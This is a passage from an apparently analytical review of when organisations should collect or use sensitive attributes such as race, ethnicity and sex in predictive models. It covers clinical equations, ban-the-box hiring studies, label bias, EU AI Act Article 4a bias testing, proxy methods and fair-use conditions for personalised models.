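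The same change may harm other patients. Oncologists reduce the dose of some cancer drugs, or withhold them, if a patient's kidneys seem weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*, a 2025 review, describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten drugs. Removing race from the older equation increased the number who would have received a lower dose or no treatment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. A lower estimate of kidney function helps someone who needs a transplant but can hurt someone who needs chemotherapy, so the estimate has to be accurate, and it isn't enough to know whether dropping race raises or lowers Black patients' results.

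Older equations for lung function compare a patient's breathing test with the results expected for someone of the same race, while newer ones use a single standard. In a 2025 study of one hospital centre, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, more Black patients and fewer White patients had abnormal results under the new standard. Over time, the lung function of Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal followed a similar course to that of Black patients with abnormal results under both equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those with normal results under both. This suggests that the new labels were accurate. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found a similar shift in results among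 patients at a safety-net hospital, but did not test whether the new labels were accurate.

The diabetes model used race to predict who would fall ill, while the lung equations used it to set the standard for normal lung function. If poor air or housing has damaged the lungs of many people in a group, comparing each of them with the rest of the group makes the damage look normal. The case for using a sensitive variable therefore requires evidence that the variable improves the prediction of something that matters to the patient.

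### Employers who may not ask about criminal records

Hiring laws give some evidence of what happens when decision-makers lose information they want. Many US states and cities have "ban-the-box" laws, which remove the box asking about criminal records from job application forms. Employers can usually still ask later in the process. Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, describe how these laws could backfire. Employers who don't want to hire people with records may try to guess who has one, and avoid young Black and Hispanic men without much education.

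The economist Amanda Agan and the law professor Sonja Starr tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect in 2015. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the applicants were all young men without a college education, with names common among either Black or White Americans. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that employers who asked about records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without one, so the box harmed people with records. But at companies that removed it, the callback gap between White and Black applicants more than quadrupled from about 0.8 percentage points, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Starr and Agan find that ‘ban the box’ laws*.

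Doleac and Hansen found that the laws reduced actual employment among young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%, as the economics site Econofact reports. Some groups gained, including older, low-skilled Black men and highly educated Black women, according to a summary by Kreuze. Econofact also cites research finding that bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 7–16%, and that allowing employers to test for drugs raised employment among low-skilled Black men by 7–30%.

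Other researchers disagree about ban-the-box laws. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. Their result held in one federal survey, but the paper found no significant effect on employment in a second, much larger one. *Are Ban-the-Box Laws Fair and Effective?* also found no discernible effect on young men without college degrees. According to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, a national study of public-sector jobs by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws helped people with criminal records and found no sign of racial stereotyping.

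The field experiment is good evidence that some private employers responded to the bans by discriminating. The evidence that this reduced Black men's employment overall is much weaker, partly because the experiment measured callbacks rather than hires and covered only two places.

The experiment also gives some support to critics who blame the employers. The law professor Zatz blames the harm on racial stereotyping rather than on the ban. J-PAL notes that employers did not treat applicants with a high school diploma differently from those with only an equivalency certificate, although the certificate predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Employers who were making the best guess from the available information would have used it.

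One remedy is to restrict how employers use a record as well as when they can see it. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the laws already bar employers from withdrawing a job offer over a record that has little to do with the job.

### The recorded outcome may be biased

All these arguments assume that the data record the outcome the decision-maker cares about, but often they record only a stand-in for it. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record who was arrested. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an extra variable can then improve predictions of the stand-in while making predictions of the real outcome worse.

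Suppose police make an arrest for one in two offences in a heavily policed area and one in four elsewhere. A man from each area has two past arrests, so the man from the heavily policed area has probably committed about four offences and the other about eight. Suppose each man's future offences will fall halfway between his past number and an average of six. The first man will then commit five more offences, leading to 2.5 arrests on average, and the second will commit seven, leading to 1.75. A model that uses neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first man, but a judge who reads this as a risk of crime will detain the man who would commit fewer offences. Without the neighbourhood, the model would score them equally.

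Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule. Let *Y* be the real outcome, *Y′* the recorded one, *Z* the extra variable and *X* the other inputs. For models whose prediction changes in a straight line with *Z*, leaving *Z* out gives better predictions of *Y* if:

*sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = − sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X)*

Among people who are alike in every other input, the variable rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the real one, or the reverse. If the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by random noise, extra information still helps.

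They also tested the idea on a synthetic copy of real health records. Hospitals choose patients for extra-care programmes partly by predicting their future medical costs, but Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick White patients because they have less access to care. Two models predicted costs, one using 150 variables, including race and past costs, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and it selected more Black patients.

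This reply shows that more data don't always make decisions better, and that an organisation can sometimes protect privacy and improve its decisions by collecting less. It doesn't show that sensitive variables should always be dropped, because that depends on how each one relates to an outcome the organisation usually can't observe. The reply is a strong objection to Rotterdam's model, which learned from people the city had chosen to investigate. It is a weaker objection to the diabetes study, whose survey included laboratory tests and so depended less on who had seen a doctor. Zink and colleagues' results also held when they tested other definitions of a cancer case.

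Limiting a model's inputs also only partly prevents bias. In experiments described in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), researchers added an artificial gender or race bias to past university admission decisions. Models that learned from opaque numerical summaries of the applications copied the bias, while models restricted to a list of understandable criteria largely did not. But when the researchers made the bias favour qualities that were more common among men, the restricted models no longer reliably avoided copying it.

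### Race may stand in for something else

Many doctors object that race is a poor substitute for the real causes of disease. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue that treating race as a sign of biological difference has led to inappropriate and harmful care. They want algorithms to account for social and environmental conditions, including the effects of racism.

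The economist Charles Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that doctors should use race to predict disease for as long as it adds information, because a variable doesn't have to cause a disease to help predict it. He accepts that knowing a patient's DNA and environment might make race irrelevant. He also considers the objection that many patients find the use of race offensive, and suspects they fear misuse of the data, given the country's history.

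Manski is right about prediction, but the objection is stronger when a doctor has to decide what to do about the risk. If poor housing explains a patient's illness, a model that records only race may identify the right patient without indicating the remedy. Its risk estimates will also be wrong for members of the group who have good housing.

In two studies, adding other variables did not fully make up for leaving out race. Coots and colleagues added ten variables to the diabetes model, including family history, income, health insurance, depression and whether the person had enough to eat, but its risk estimates were still inaccurate for different racial groups. Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance to their model, and family history still predicted cancer better for White participants.

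Replacing race with other variables can also conflict with data minimisation. A patient who would rather not state their race may be no more willing to answer questions about depression and hunger. An organisation that drops one sensitive variable and adds several others may not have collected less sensitive data.

### Accurate about what?

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Cofone (2025) rejects the idea that fairness generally reduces accuracy. A model's accuracy is measured only against the output its designers chose. An employer who wants good employees might build a model that selects applicants who resemble the current staff. If the company has rarely hired women, the model can be very accurate at finding similar people while doing a bad job of finding good employees. Correcting it in favour of women would lower its measured accuracy but might help the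 employer hire better people.

Cofone also argues that several definitions of fairness, such as predictive parity and equal error rates, already include accuracy and so can't conflict with it. This part is less convincing. Di Bello and Gong's coin toss gives both groups equal error rates but is useless, which shows that a model can become fairer by this definition while becoming less accurate.

The main argument is strongest where designers have to invent a measure of success, as they do for a good employee or a deserving student. It is weaker where people broadly agree on the outcome and can measure it well, as with a cancer diagnosis. It also means that when the output is badly chosen, better predictions don't justify asking about ethnicity, and a lack of improvement doesn't show that the question is useless. Even with a good output, a gain for the average person can hide a loss for some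 groups, as discussed in the later section on individual choice.

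## Collecting sensitive data only to test and correct a system

An organisation can find out whether its model harms a group only if it knows who belongs to that group. For instance, a lender may suspect that it refuses Roma applicants more often than other applicants with similar finances. To check, it has to record the ethnicity of at least some applicants, even if it does not want to consider ethnicity in its decisions. Audit-only use is a compromise in which the lender uses the data for its tests but not to score applicants.

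### Why deleting a variable does not delete its effect

A model that does not use ethnicity can still discriminate by ethnicity, as Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) show with standard regression models in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*. They conclude that regulators are pursuing two contradictory aims when they try to prevent discrimination and also minimise the collection of personal data.

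The argument rests on a textbook result in statistics called omitted-variable bias. Suppose a company wants a model to propose monthly salaries and trains it on past pay. In the past, pay depended on years of education, *x*, and on whether a person belonged to a disadvantaged group, *s*, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

*y = b0 + b1·x + b2·s + e*

Here *y* is pay, *b0* is a fixed starting amount, and *b1* is what each year of education adds to pay. *b2* is the difference in pay between a member of the group and a non-member with the same education, and *e* is random noise. If managers discriminated against the group, *b2* is negative.

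Now the company leaves out *s* and fits a straight line to education and pay alone. The usual method, least squares, gives the line this slope:

*slope = cov(x, y) / var(x)*

The covariance, cov(*x*, *y*), measures how far education and pay rise together, and the variance, var(*x*), measures how much education differs between people. We can replace *y* with the formula for past pay. The constant *b0* never changes, so its covariance with education is zero, and so on average is that of the noise. The covariance of education with itself is simply var(*x*). That leaves:

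*slope = b1 + b2 × cov(x, s) / var(x)*

The slope therefore differs from *b1* unless the group suffered no pay gap or education is uncorrelated with group membership. Suppose that a year of education added €100, that members earned €500 less, and that the ratio of cov(*x*, *s*) to var(*x*) is −0.1, meaning that the share of people who belong to the group falls by about ten percentage points with each extra year of education. The slope is then 100 + (−500 × −0.1) = €150. The extra €50 arises because more educated people were less likely to belong to the group that managers underpaid.

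### Fitting a model with the variable and using it without

The company can avoid this error by including *s* when it fits the model and removing it afterwards. Least squares then recovers roughly €100 for a year of education and −€500 for group membership. To remove *s*, the company gives everyone the same value. If half the workforce belongs to the group, that value can be 0.5, which makes the group term −€250 for every employee. Žliobaitė and Custers point out that the finished model does not need race as an input.

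To see who loses when the company skips this step, suppose that members of the group average 12 years of education and other employees average 14, with a standard deviation of two years in each group. Pay starts from *b0* = €1,000. These figures produce the ratio of −0.1. The line fitted without *s* is 100 + 150*x*, and the corrected formula is 750 + 100*x*.

| Years of education | Past pay, non-members | Past pay, members | Model fitted without *s* | Model fitted with *s* and used without it |
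|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €2,000 | €1,500 | €1,600 | €1,750 |
| 13 | €2,300 | €1,800 | €2,050 | €2,050 |
| 16 | €2,600 | €2,100 | €2,500 | €2,350 |

The model fitted without *s* sets pay too low for people with less than the average 13 years of education, by €50 a month for each year below 13, and too high for people with more. Someone with ten years of education loses €150 a month, whichever group they belong to. Because the disadvantaged group has less education on average, its members lose an average of €50 a month, while other employees gain an average of €50.

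The average gap in past pay was €700, of which €200 came from the difference in education. The model fitted without *s* reduces the gap to €300, and the corrected model to €200. Leaving out the variable therefore removes most of the discrimination in this example, but the remaining €100 persists through the effect of education, which also hurts poorly educated people outside the group.

The corrected model is worse at predicting past pay because past pay included the discrimination that the company wants to remove. Ignoring random noise, the corrected model's typical error is €250, compared with about €224 for the model fitted without *s*. If the company chooses between the models only by their error on past pay, it will choose the one that still discriminates.

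The correction depends on a judgement about why members earned €500 less than others with the same education, because the data can't establish the reason. If members also had less work experience, part of the difference might not be discrimination. In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, the differences between racial groups reflected real risk, so giving everyone the same value for race would have brought back the errors that the researchers wanted to avoid.

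The formula also assumes that education adds the same amount to everyone's pay. Zink and colleagues found that a family history of cancer predicted the disease for White patients but hardly at all for Black patients, so no single corrected weight would suit both. Many machine-learning models have no separate term for *s* to fix at one value, although a developer can instead average each person's scores across the groups, as Coots and colleagues did. The method also doesn't address discrimination in schools that left one group with less education.

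The conflict with data minimisation is also narrower than Žliobaitė and Custers suggest. The company needs to know the group membership of the people in its training data, but not of everyone who later applies for a job. A sample of past employees who agreed to disclose this information might be enough.

### What Article 4a of the AI Act allows

The GDPR generally bans the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, so an organisation in the EU needs an exemption before it can use such data in a test. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contained an exemption only for providers (organisations that develop AI systems) of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes systems for deciding on loans and social benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026) replaced that exemption with a wider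 one, Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 of the new article covers the same providers as before. Paragraph 2 adds organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A bank that buys its credit model from a software company can now itself rely on the exemption. The European Parliament and Council explain the wider exemption with the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from using public services.

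Both paragraphs allow the processing only "exceptionally", and only as far as it is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Under paragraph 2, the bias must also be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The organisation must meet six conditions in every case.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | Example for a lender testing for ethnic bias |
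|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The lender first considers whether it can run the test without real applicants' ethnicity |
| (b) Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and the marketing department's software cannot read the file |
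| (c) Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls | A few named testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the lender logs each time they open the file |
| (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them | The lender does not send the file to a partner company |
| (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The lender does not keep the file in case it becomes useful later |
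| (f) The organisation's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do | A regulator can ask to read the lender's reasons |

A lender that wants to test for bias by sex or age does not need this exemption, because neither is a special category. It still has to follow the ordinary data minimisation rule.

The article does not set a number of records, but statistics can help show how many a test needs. Suppose a lender refuses 15% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% of those from another. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the margin of error on the five-point gap is about three points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. With 50 from each, the margin is about 13 points, so the test would show very little. A large bank could therefore struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of a million customers for this test. A small bank might have too few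 applicants from a minority to get a useful result.

The deletion rule makes it harder to test a model repeatedly. A model that was fair last year may not be fair this year, because the lender's customers or the economy have changed. If the lender deletes the ethnicity data after each correction, as condition (e) requires, it has to ask people for it again before the next test.

Paragraph 2 also states that it does not create "any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A lender can already use the exemption to look for discrimination, but the Act does not yet require this.

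### The dispute over "strictly necessary"

The original exemption also required strict necessity. When the European Commission proposed Article 4a on 19 November 2025, it dropped the word "strictly". Providers of high-risk systems would only have had to show that the processing was "necessary", and everyone else would have had to show that it was "necessary and proportionate".

Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, distinguishes strict necessity from ordinary necessity. Processing normally counts as necessary if no less intrusive method would work about as well and be reasonable for the organisation to use. Strict necessity sets a higher bar, but it could mean either that detecting the bias would be impossible without the sensitive data, or only that the organisation has to search harder for an alternative before collecting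 them. Papageorgiou was writing about Article 10(5), but the question remains open under the new article, which uses the same words.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), two data protection authorities supported the wider exemption in principle. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias may harm many more people than testing exposes. But they wanted the strict test restored for everyone and asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such data. They also warned that the Commission's draft left unclear whether these organisations would have a duty to test. In a statement the next day, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) repeated that organisations should use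 the data only where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious".

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the technology industry association CCIA Europe welcomed the wider exemption, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending it to all AI systems. It also reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors asked for the strict necessity requirement to be restored.

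Parliament and the governments of the member states reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The authorities got most of what they had asked for. The final text requires strict necessity in both paragraphs, gives the example of permits and licences, and makes clear that paragraph 2 creates no duty. It lists the kinds of harm that the bias must be likely to cause, instead of using the phrase "sufficiently serious". A separate proposal to amend the GDPR, covered in a later section, could change the rules on sensitive data again.

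In June 2026, the European Disability Forum (EDF) criticised the restored wording in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*. It agreed that organisations must find and correct bias against disabled people, but objected to the law letting them use sensitive data without consent. The organisation that wants the data often decides for itself whether it needs them, how much it needs, and whether it has kept within the limits. EDF doubts that a ban on re-use will work if nobody checks. It adds that civil society did not ask for the change, and that networks of equality and human rights bodies have warned that it could normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted the article to exclude children's data.

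EDF is also concerned about what counts as correction. Speech recognition may work badly for people with atypical speech, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more recordings of them. A company might then use the recordings to improve a product it sells without paying the people who supplied them or giving them a say, which the briefing calls "turning inclusion into extraction".

Condition (f) partly answers the objection about self-assessment, since a regulator can demand the written reasons, but only if it has the staff. Rotterdam's unused bias script and its reuse of job-coaching records support EDF's scepticism. The objection about consent is harder to assess. If people can refuse, those with most reason to fear discrimination may be missing from the test meant to detect it. If they can't refuse, the organisation imposes a privacy risk on them for a benefit that may go to others.

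### What can go wrong when an organisation records identity

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe the risks of this kind of collection in more detail in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. Both worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by philanthropy and companies. They reject the idea that enough data and clever methods will overcome discrimination, but they do not oppose all collection.

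Some of the risks fall on individuals. A list of people's ethnicity or sexuality is useful to anyone who wants to discriminate against them, and government agencies increasingly request data that companies hold. Even a well-meaning organisation may use the data for a new purpose. The US government built a tool called PATTERN from prisoners' demographic and criminal records, to assess their risk of reoffending and choose suitable programmes for them. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons began using it to decide whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic.

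People who learn that an organisation is sharing sensitive data may stop providing it. Andrus and Villeneuve cite Grindr, a dating app whose users became much less willing to state their HIV status after it emerged that the company had passed this information to analytics firms. A bias test can lose data in the same way, and the people who withhold theirs are unlikely to be a random sample.

Categories cause a different problem. The race someone ticks on a form may not match the race that strangers assume, and either may differ from how the person describes themselves. If a landlord turns people away because of how they look, a test based on the ticked boxes can miss some of the discrimination. Broad categories can also hide discrimination. Researchers in the United States have tried to separate Asian American and Pacific Islander groups in health and education data, because the combined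 figures conceal the disadvantages of some groups. Someone whose gender identity is missing from the form can't appear in the results.

The organisation also usually decides what counts as bias. It can pick the fairness measure it does best on, adjust the model until the figures look good, and present the system as fair. Andrus and Villeneuve point to the insurance industry, which defended charging some demographic groups more by promoting "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. They also warn that searching for bias can distract from whether to use a system at all. A fraud model could flag every ethnic group at the same rate and still be needlessly intrusive for all of them.

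This argument rests mostly on examples and earlier scholarship, so it shows what can happen, not how often. Some of the problems are easier to limit in an audit than in a decision system, because a tester can work with a small sample, use several definitions of race and delete the file afterwards. Better security does not address the complaint about who defines fairness, however. Addressing it requires giving someone outside the organisation a say in how the test is run. Amsterdam, whose bias tests a later section describes, consulted residents on its model.

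### Mortgages and other loans in the United States

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most large mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex and report the answers to the government. Applicants may decline, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record what it can judge from their appearance or surname. The information is for auditing, and the lender may not use it to decide on the loan. The government publishes a version of the records, so researchers and journalists can also compare refusal rates.

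Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in applications for credit cards, car loans and most other consumer credit. One exception allows a lender to ask as part of a "self-test" of whether it obeys the law, provided it tells applicants they need not answer.

Loans to small businesses fall between the two. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to record whether women or minorities own the businesses that apply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue the detailed rule until 2023, and then postponed it. In November 2025 it moved to narrow the rule and delay it further. That month it also moved to end liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending practices that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent. Ending this liability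 would weaken a lender's legal reason to test its models for such effects.

Fear of liability can also discourage testing. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to correct it may be in a worse legal position than one that never tested for it. They add that in many fields the law forbids only asking people for sensitive data, not using it to assess discrimination. Companies therefore have an incentive to infer the data instead of asking for it.

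### Guessing the missing variable

A common American method for guessing race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. In a simplified, invented example with two groups, 60% of people with a certain surname belong to a minority and 40% to the majority. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of all minority members and 4 in 10,000 of all majority members. To combine the two clues, the tester multiplies them for each group:

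*minority: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6; majority: 0.4 × 4 = 1.6*

The estimated probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 27%. Based on the surname alone, the estimate would have been 60%. The lender can then compare refusal rates using these probabilities, or assign each person to the more likely group.

The method is cheap and needs no new questions, but its errors can distort the test. Suppose a lender has 1,000 minority applicants and 1,000 majority applicants. It refuses 30% of applicants from district A and 10% of those from district B, whatever their ethnicity. If 500 of the minority applicants and 100 of the majority applicants live in A, the lender refuses 20% of minority applicants and 12% of majority applicants, a gap of eight percentage points. If the tester uses district as a proxy for ethnicity, counting everyone in A as minority and everyone in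 B as majority, the gap appears to be 20 points.

The proxy exaggerates the gap here because it is related to refusals as well as ethnicity. If its errors were unrelated to refusals, it would mix the two groups together and make the gap look smaller than it is. Papageorgiou cites research in which common proxy methods tended to overstate disparities. The accuracy of these methods also varies between groups. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that BISG also can't separate Asian Americans from Pacific Islanders, because it uses US census categories.

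A proxy is sometimes the better measure. If employers discriminate against people with foreign-sounding names, a tester may learn more from applicants' surnames than from their own descriptions of their ethnicity.

European organisations cannot avoid the rules on sensitive data by using proxies. Papageorgiou argues that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive personal data under the GDPR even when the guess is wrong, because the law's definition of personal data does not depend on whether the information is true. Surnames and postcodes may also count as sensitive when an organisation uses them to infer ethnicity, since the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly. Methods that estimate only the make-up of a whole dataset, such as the percentage of women in it, may be an exception if they do not link a guess to any individual.

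A lender that wants to use proxies therefore has to show that they are necessary. Papageorgiou compares proxies with direct questions on three criteria.

- **Intrusiveness:** Proxies require more data about each person, and people have no say in how the organisation labels them. But a thief who steals a file of surnames and postcodes still has to work out each person's ethnicity, whereas a file of direct answers can be misused immediately.
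- **Effectiveness:** Good data from the people themselves usually give the most accurate test. The convenience of a proxy does not count here.
- **Reasonableness:** Cost and feasibility do count, which favours proxies when an organisation already holds the surnames and would have to contact every customer to ask about ethnicity. Papageorgiou adds that an unethical method should not count as reasonable, and some ethicists object to any attempt to predict a person's identity.

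For Papageorgiou, the outcome depends on the individual case. If a lender already has an application form, an optional question seems easier to defend than a guess, because the answer is likely to be more accurate and the applicant knows about it. This may not hold when the lender is testing old records and can no longer reach many of the applicants.

### Trusted third parties and synthetic data

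The organisation could also test its model without learning anyone's ethnicity. An independent body could collect people's answers and return only the totals. Secure multiparty computation can hide individual answers from that body too.

A simple version splits each answer into two numbers. Minority applicants have the value 1, and everyone else has 0. A minority applicant's device picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to one organisation. It sends −36 to another, so that the two numbers add up to 1. Neither number reveals the applicant's answer by itself. Each organisation adds up the numbers it holds for all the refused applicants, and the two totals add up to the number of minority members among them. They can do the same for the accepted applicants and compute the refusal rates. The method protects individuals as long as the two organisations do not combine their records.

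Andrus and Villeneuve report that Meta and Airbnb have started exploring arrangements with third parties. They find that encryption and anonymisation can reduce the risk of exposure, but that anonymisation can also bias the results. Neither technique gives people control over the categories or over what the organisation does with its findings. To provide that control, Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data that people have chosen to pool, or cooperatives run by their members. These could let a community decide how to define its membership and what a fairness test should measure. But poorer people might join mainly for the money, and members' data can still reveal things about non-members. Companies also have little reason to work with a trust unless the law or public pressure forces them to.

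Article 4a makes such arrangements legally uncertain in the EU. Condition (d) bars "other parties" from receiving or accessing the special-category data, and it is unclear whether this includes a contractor that acts only on the lender's instructions. If an independent body collects the answers itself, the lender has no data to transfer. But the exemption covers only providers and deployers of AI, so any other body would need a different legal basis, such as respondents' explicit consent. Article 4a may therefore discourage one of the safer ways to run a test, although its conditions are meant to prevent misuse.

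Condition (a) points organisations towards synthetic data, which a computer generates to replace records about real people. In EDF's example, the computer replaces Anna, a 35-year-old electrician, with Betty, a fictional 36-year-old plumber. Synthetic data is meant to preserve the patterns in the real data, but EDF warns that it can also preserve the gaps and biases. If a lender's records include hardly any disabled applicants, the computer has little data from which to generate realistic ones.

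Synthetic data can still show how a model responds to a deliberate change, as when Lighthouse Reports altered the recorded gender in Rotterdam's training data. They are less useful for finding out whether a lender refuses more minority applicants in practice, because the synthetic records must then reproduce the real relationships between ethnicity, income and the other variables. A generator can learn those relationships only from data that already include ethnicity.

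## Letting each person choose what to disclose

An organisation can also let each person decide whether to disclose sensitive information. On this view, it may ask for a sensitive fact only if disclosing it helps that person, and it must not treat anyone worse for declining.

Suppose the lender in the opening example makes its question about separation optional. It refuses anyone with a score above 10%, and it gives applicants who leave the question blank the 13% they would have received without it. The 20 applicants who recently separated can say so, get a score of 5% and receive a loan. The lender refuses the other 80, whose score stays at 13%. The decisions are the same as with a compulsory question, but only the people who benefit need to answer.

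With many real models, disclosing a fact can make a person's prediction worse, and an organisation can penalise them for leaving an answer blank.

### Two conditions for asking

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) sets two "fair use" conditions that a model should meet before it uses group attributes such as sex, age group or HIV status. The term comes from the copyright rule that allows some uses of a protected work without the owner's permission.

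The conditions compare a generic model, trained without the group attributes, with a personalised model trained with them. Let *R₀(g)* be the generic model's error rate for group *g*. Let *R(g, r)* be the personalised model's error rate for the members of group *g* when they report that they belong to group *r*. For every group *g*, the model must satisfy:

*Rationality: R₀(g) − R(g, g) ≥ 0*

*Envy-freeness: R(g, r) − R(g, g) ≥ 0, for every other group r*

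Rationality means that a group does at least as well when its members report their attributes as it would under the generic model. The group-level gain is the difference in performance between the two. Envy-freeness means that no group would get better predictions by reporting another group's attributes.

A model that fails either condition gives people a reason not to answer honestly. For example, women over 60 might get more accurate results by leaving their sex blank or ticking "man". If the model meets both conditions, people who want the most accurate prediction can expect to do at least as well by answering truthfully as by lying or not answering. They may still prefer not to answer, because answering may not improve their prediction.

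### Winners and losers among sleep-apnoea patients

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied the conditions to a model that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained two models on the records of 1,152 patients, one with sex and age group as inputs and one without.

| Group | Patients | Error, generic model | Error, personalised model | Group-level gain (points) |
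|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| All patients | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

The personalised model breaks the rationality condition for men under 30 and women over 60, who get less accurate results when they disclose their sex and age. Women under 30 have by far the most to gain from disclosing. A developer who saw only the bottom row would miss these differences and conclude that the clinic should ask for both attributes.

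The differences amount to only a few patients. The total number of errors fell from about 235 to 224, while women over 60 had about three more errors and men under 30 about one more. These counts also come from the patients whose records trained the models, which tends to make a model with more variables look more accurate than it is. When Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the same type of model on patients they had held back from training, the personalised version's error rate was 1.0 percentage point higher than the generic version's overall, and 9.6 points higher for the worst-affected group. No group had fewer errors. On that evidence, the clinic had no good reason to use sex and age group in this model.

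### How a better average can hurt a group

A training program usually selects the model with the fewest errors across all records. That model may make more errors in one group if this prevents a larger number elsewhere. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented set of 101 patients.

| Group | Patients | Have the disease | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
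| Young women | 24 | None | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | All | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | All | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model knows nothing about sex or age, so its best option is to predict that everyone is healthy, which is wrong for 50 people. The personalised model starts from a fixed score *a*, adds *y* points if the patient is young and *w* points if the patient is a woman, and predicts disease when the total is above zero. To be right about three of the groups, it needs:

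*older men: a < 0; young men: a + y > 0; older women: a + w > 0*

A young woman's score is *a + y + w*, which equals *(a + y) + (a + w) − a*. Both sums in brackets are positive, and *a* is negative, so subtracting it makes the total larger. The model must therefore predict disease for young women, all of whom are healthy. A model of this form gets at least one of the four groups wrong whatever values it uses, so the training program chooses values that misclassify the smallest group.

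A separate adjustment for each combination of sex and age would solve the problem here, but in real data each adjustment would be based on fewer patients. Developers can create the same kind of harm when they choose between finished models. If a model can use only one of two medical tests, and each test works best for a different group, picking the model with the lowest overall error may favour the larger group.

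### One extra model, and what it found in kidney patients

To check the conditions, an organisation that already has a personalised model needs to train only one more model, without the group attributes. It then runs both models on records not used for training and compares their errors group by group. To check for envy, it changes the group attributes in each record to those of another group and runs the personalised model again.

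Six groups need six comparisons for rationality and 30 for envy-freeness. Some of these 36 will look bad by chance, so the organisation should require stronger evidence for each than it would for a single comparison.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this on six clinical datasets. When they added group attributes to a simple model in the usual way, at least one group had a significantly higher or avoidable error in four of the six. They used a 10% significance level, so some of these results may be false alarms. No single way of building the model avoided the problem on every dataset, and they conclude that the most reliable safeguard is to check for it.

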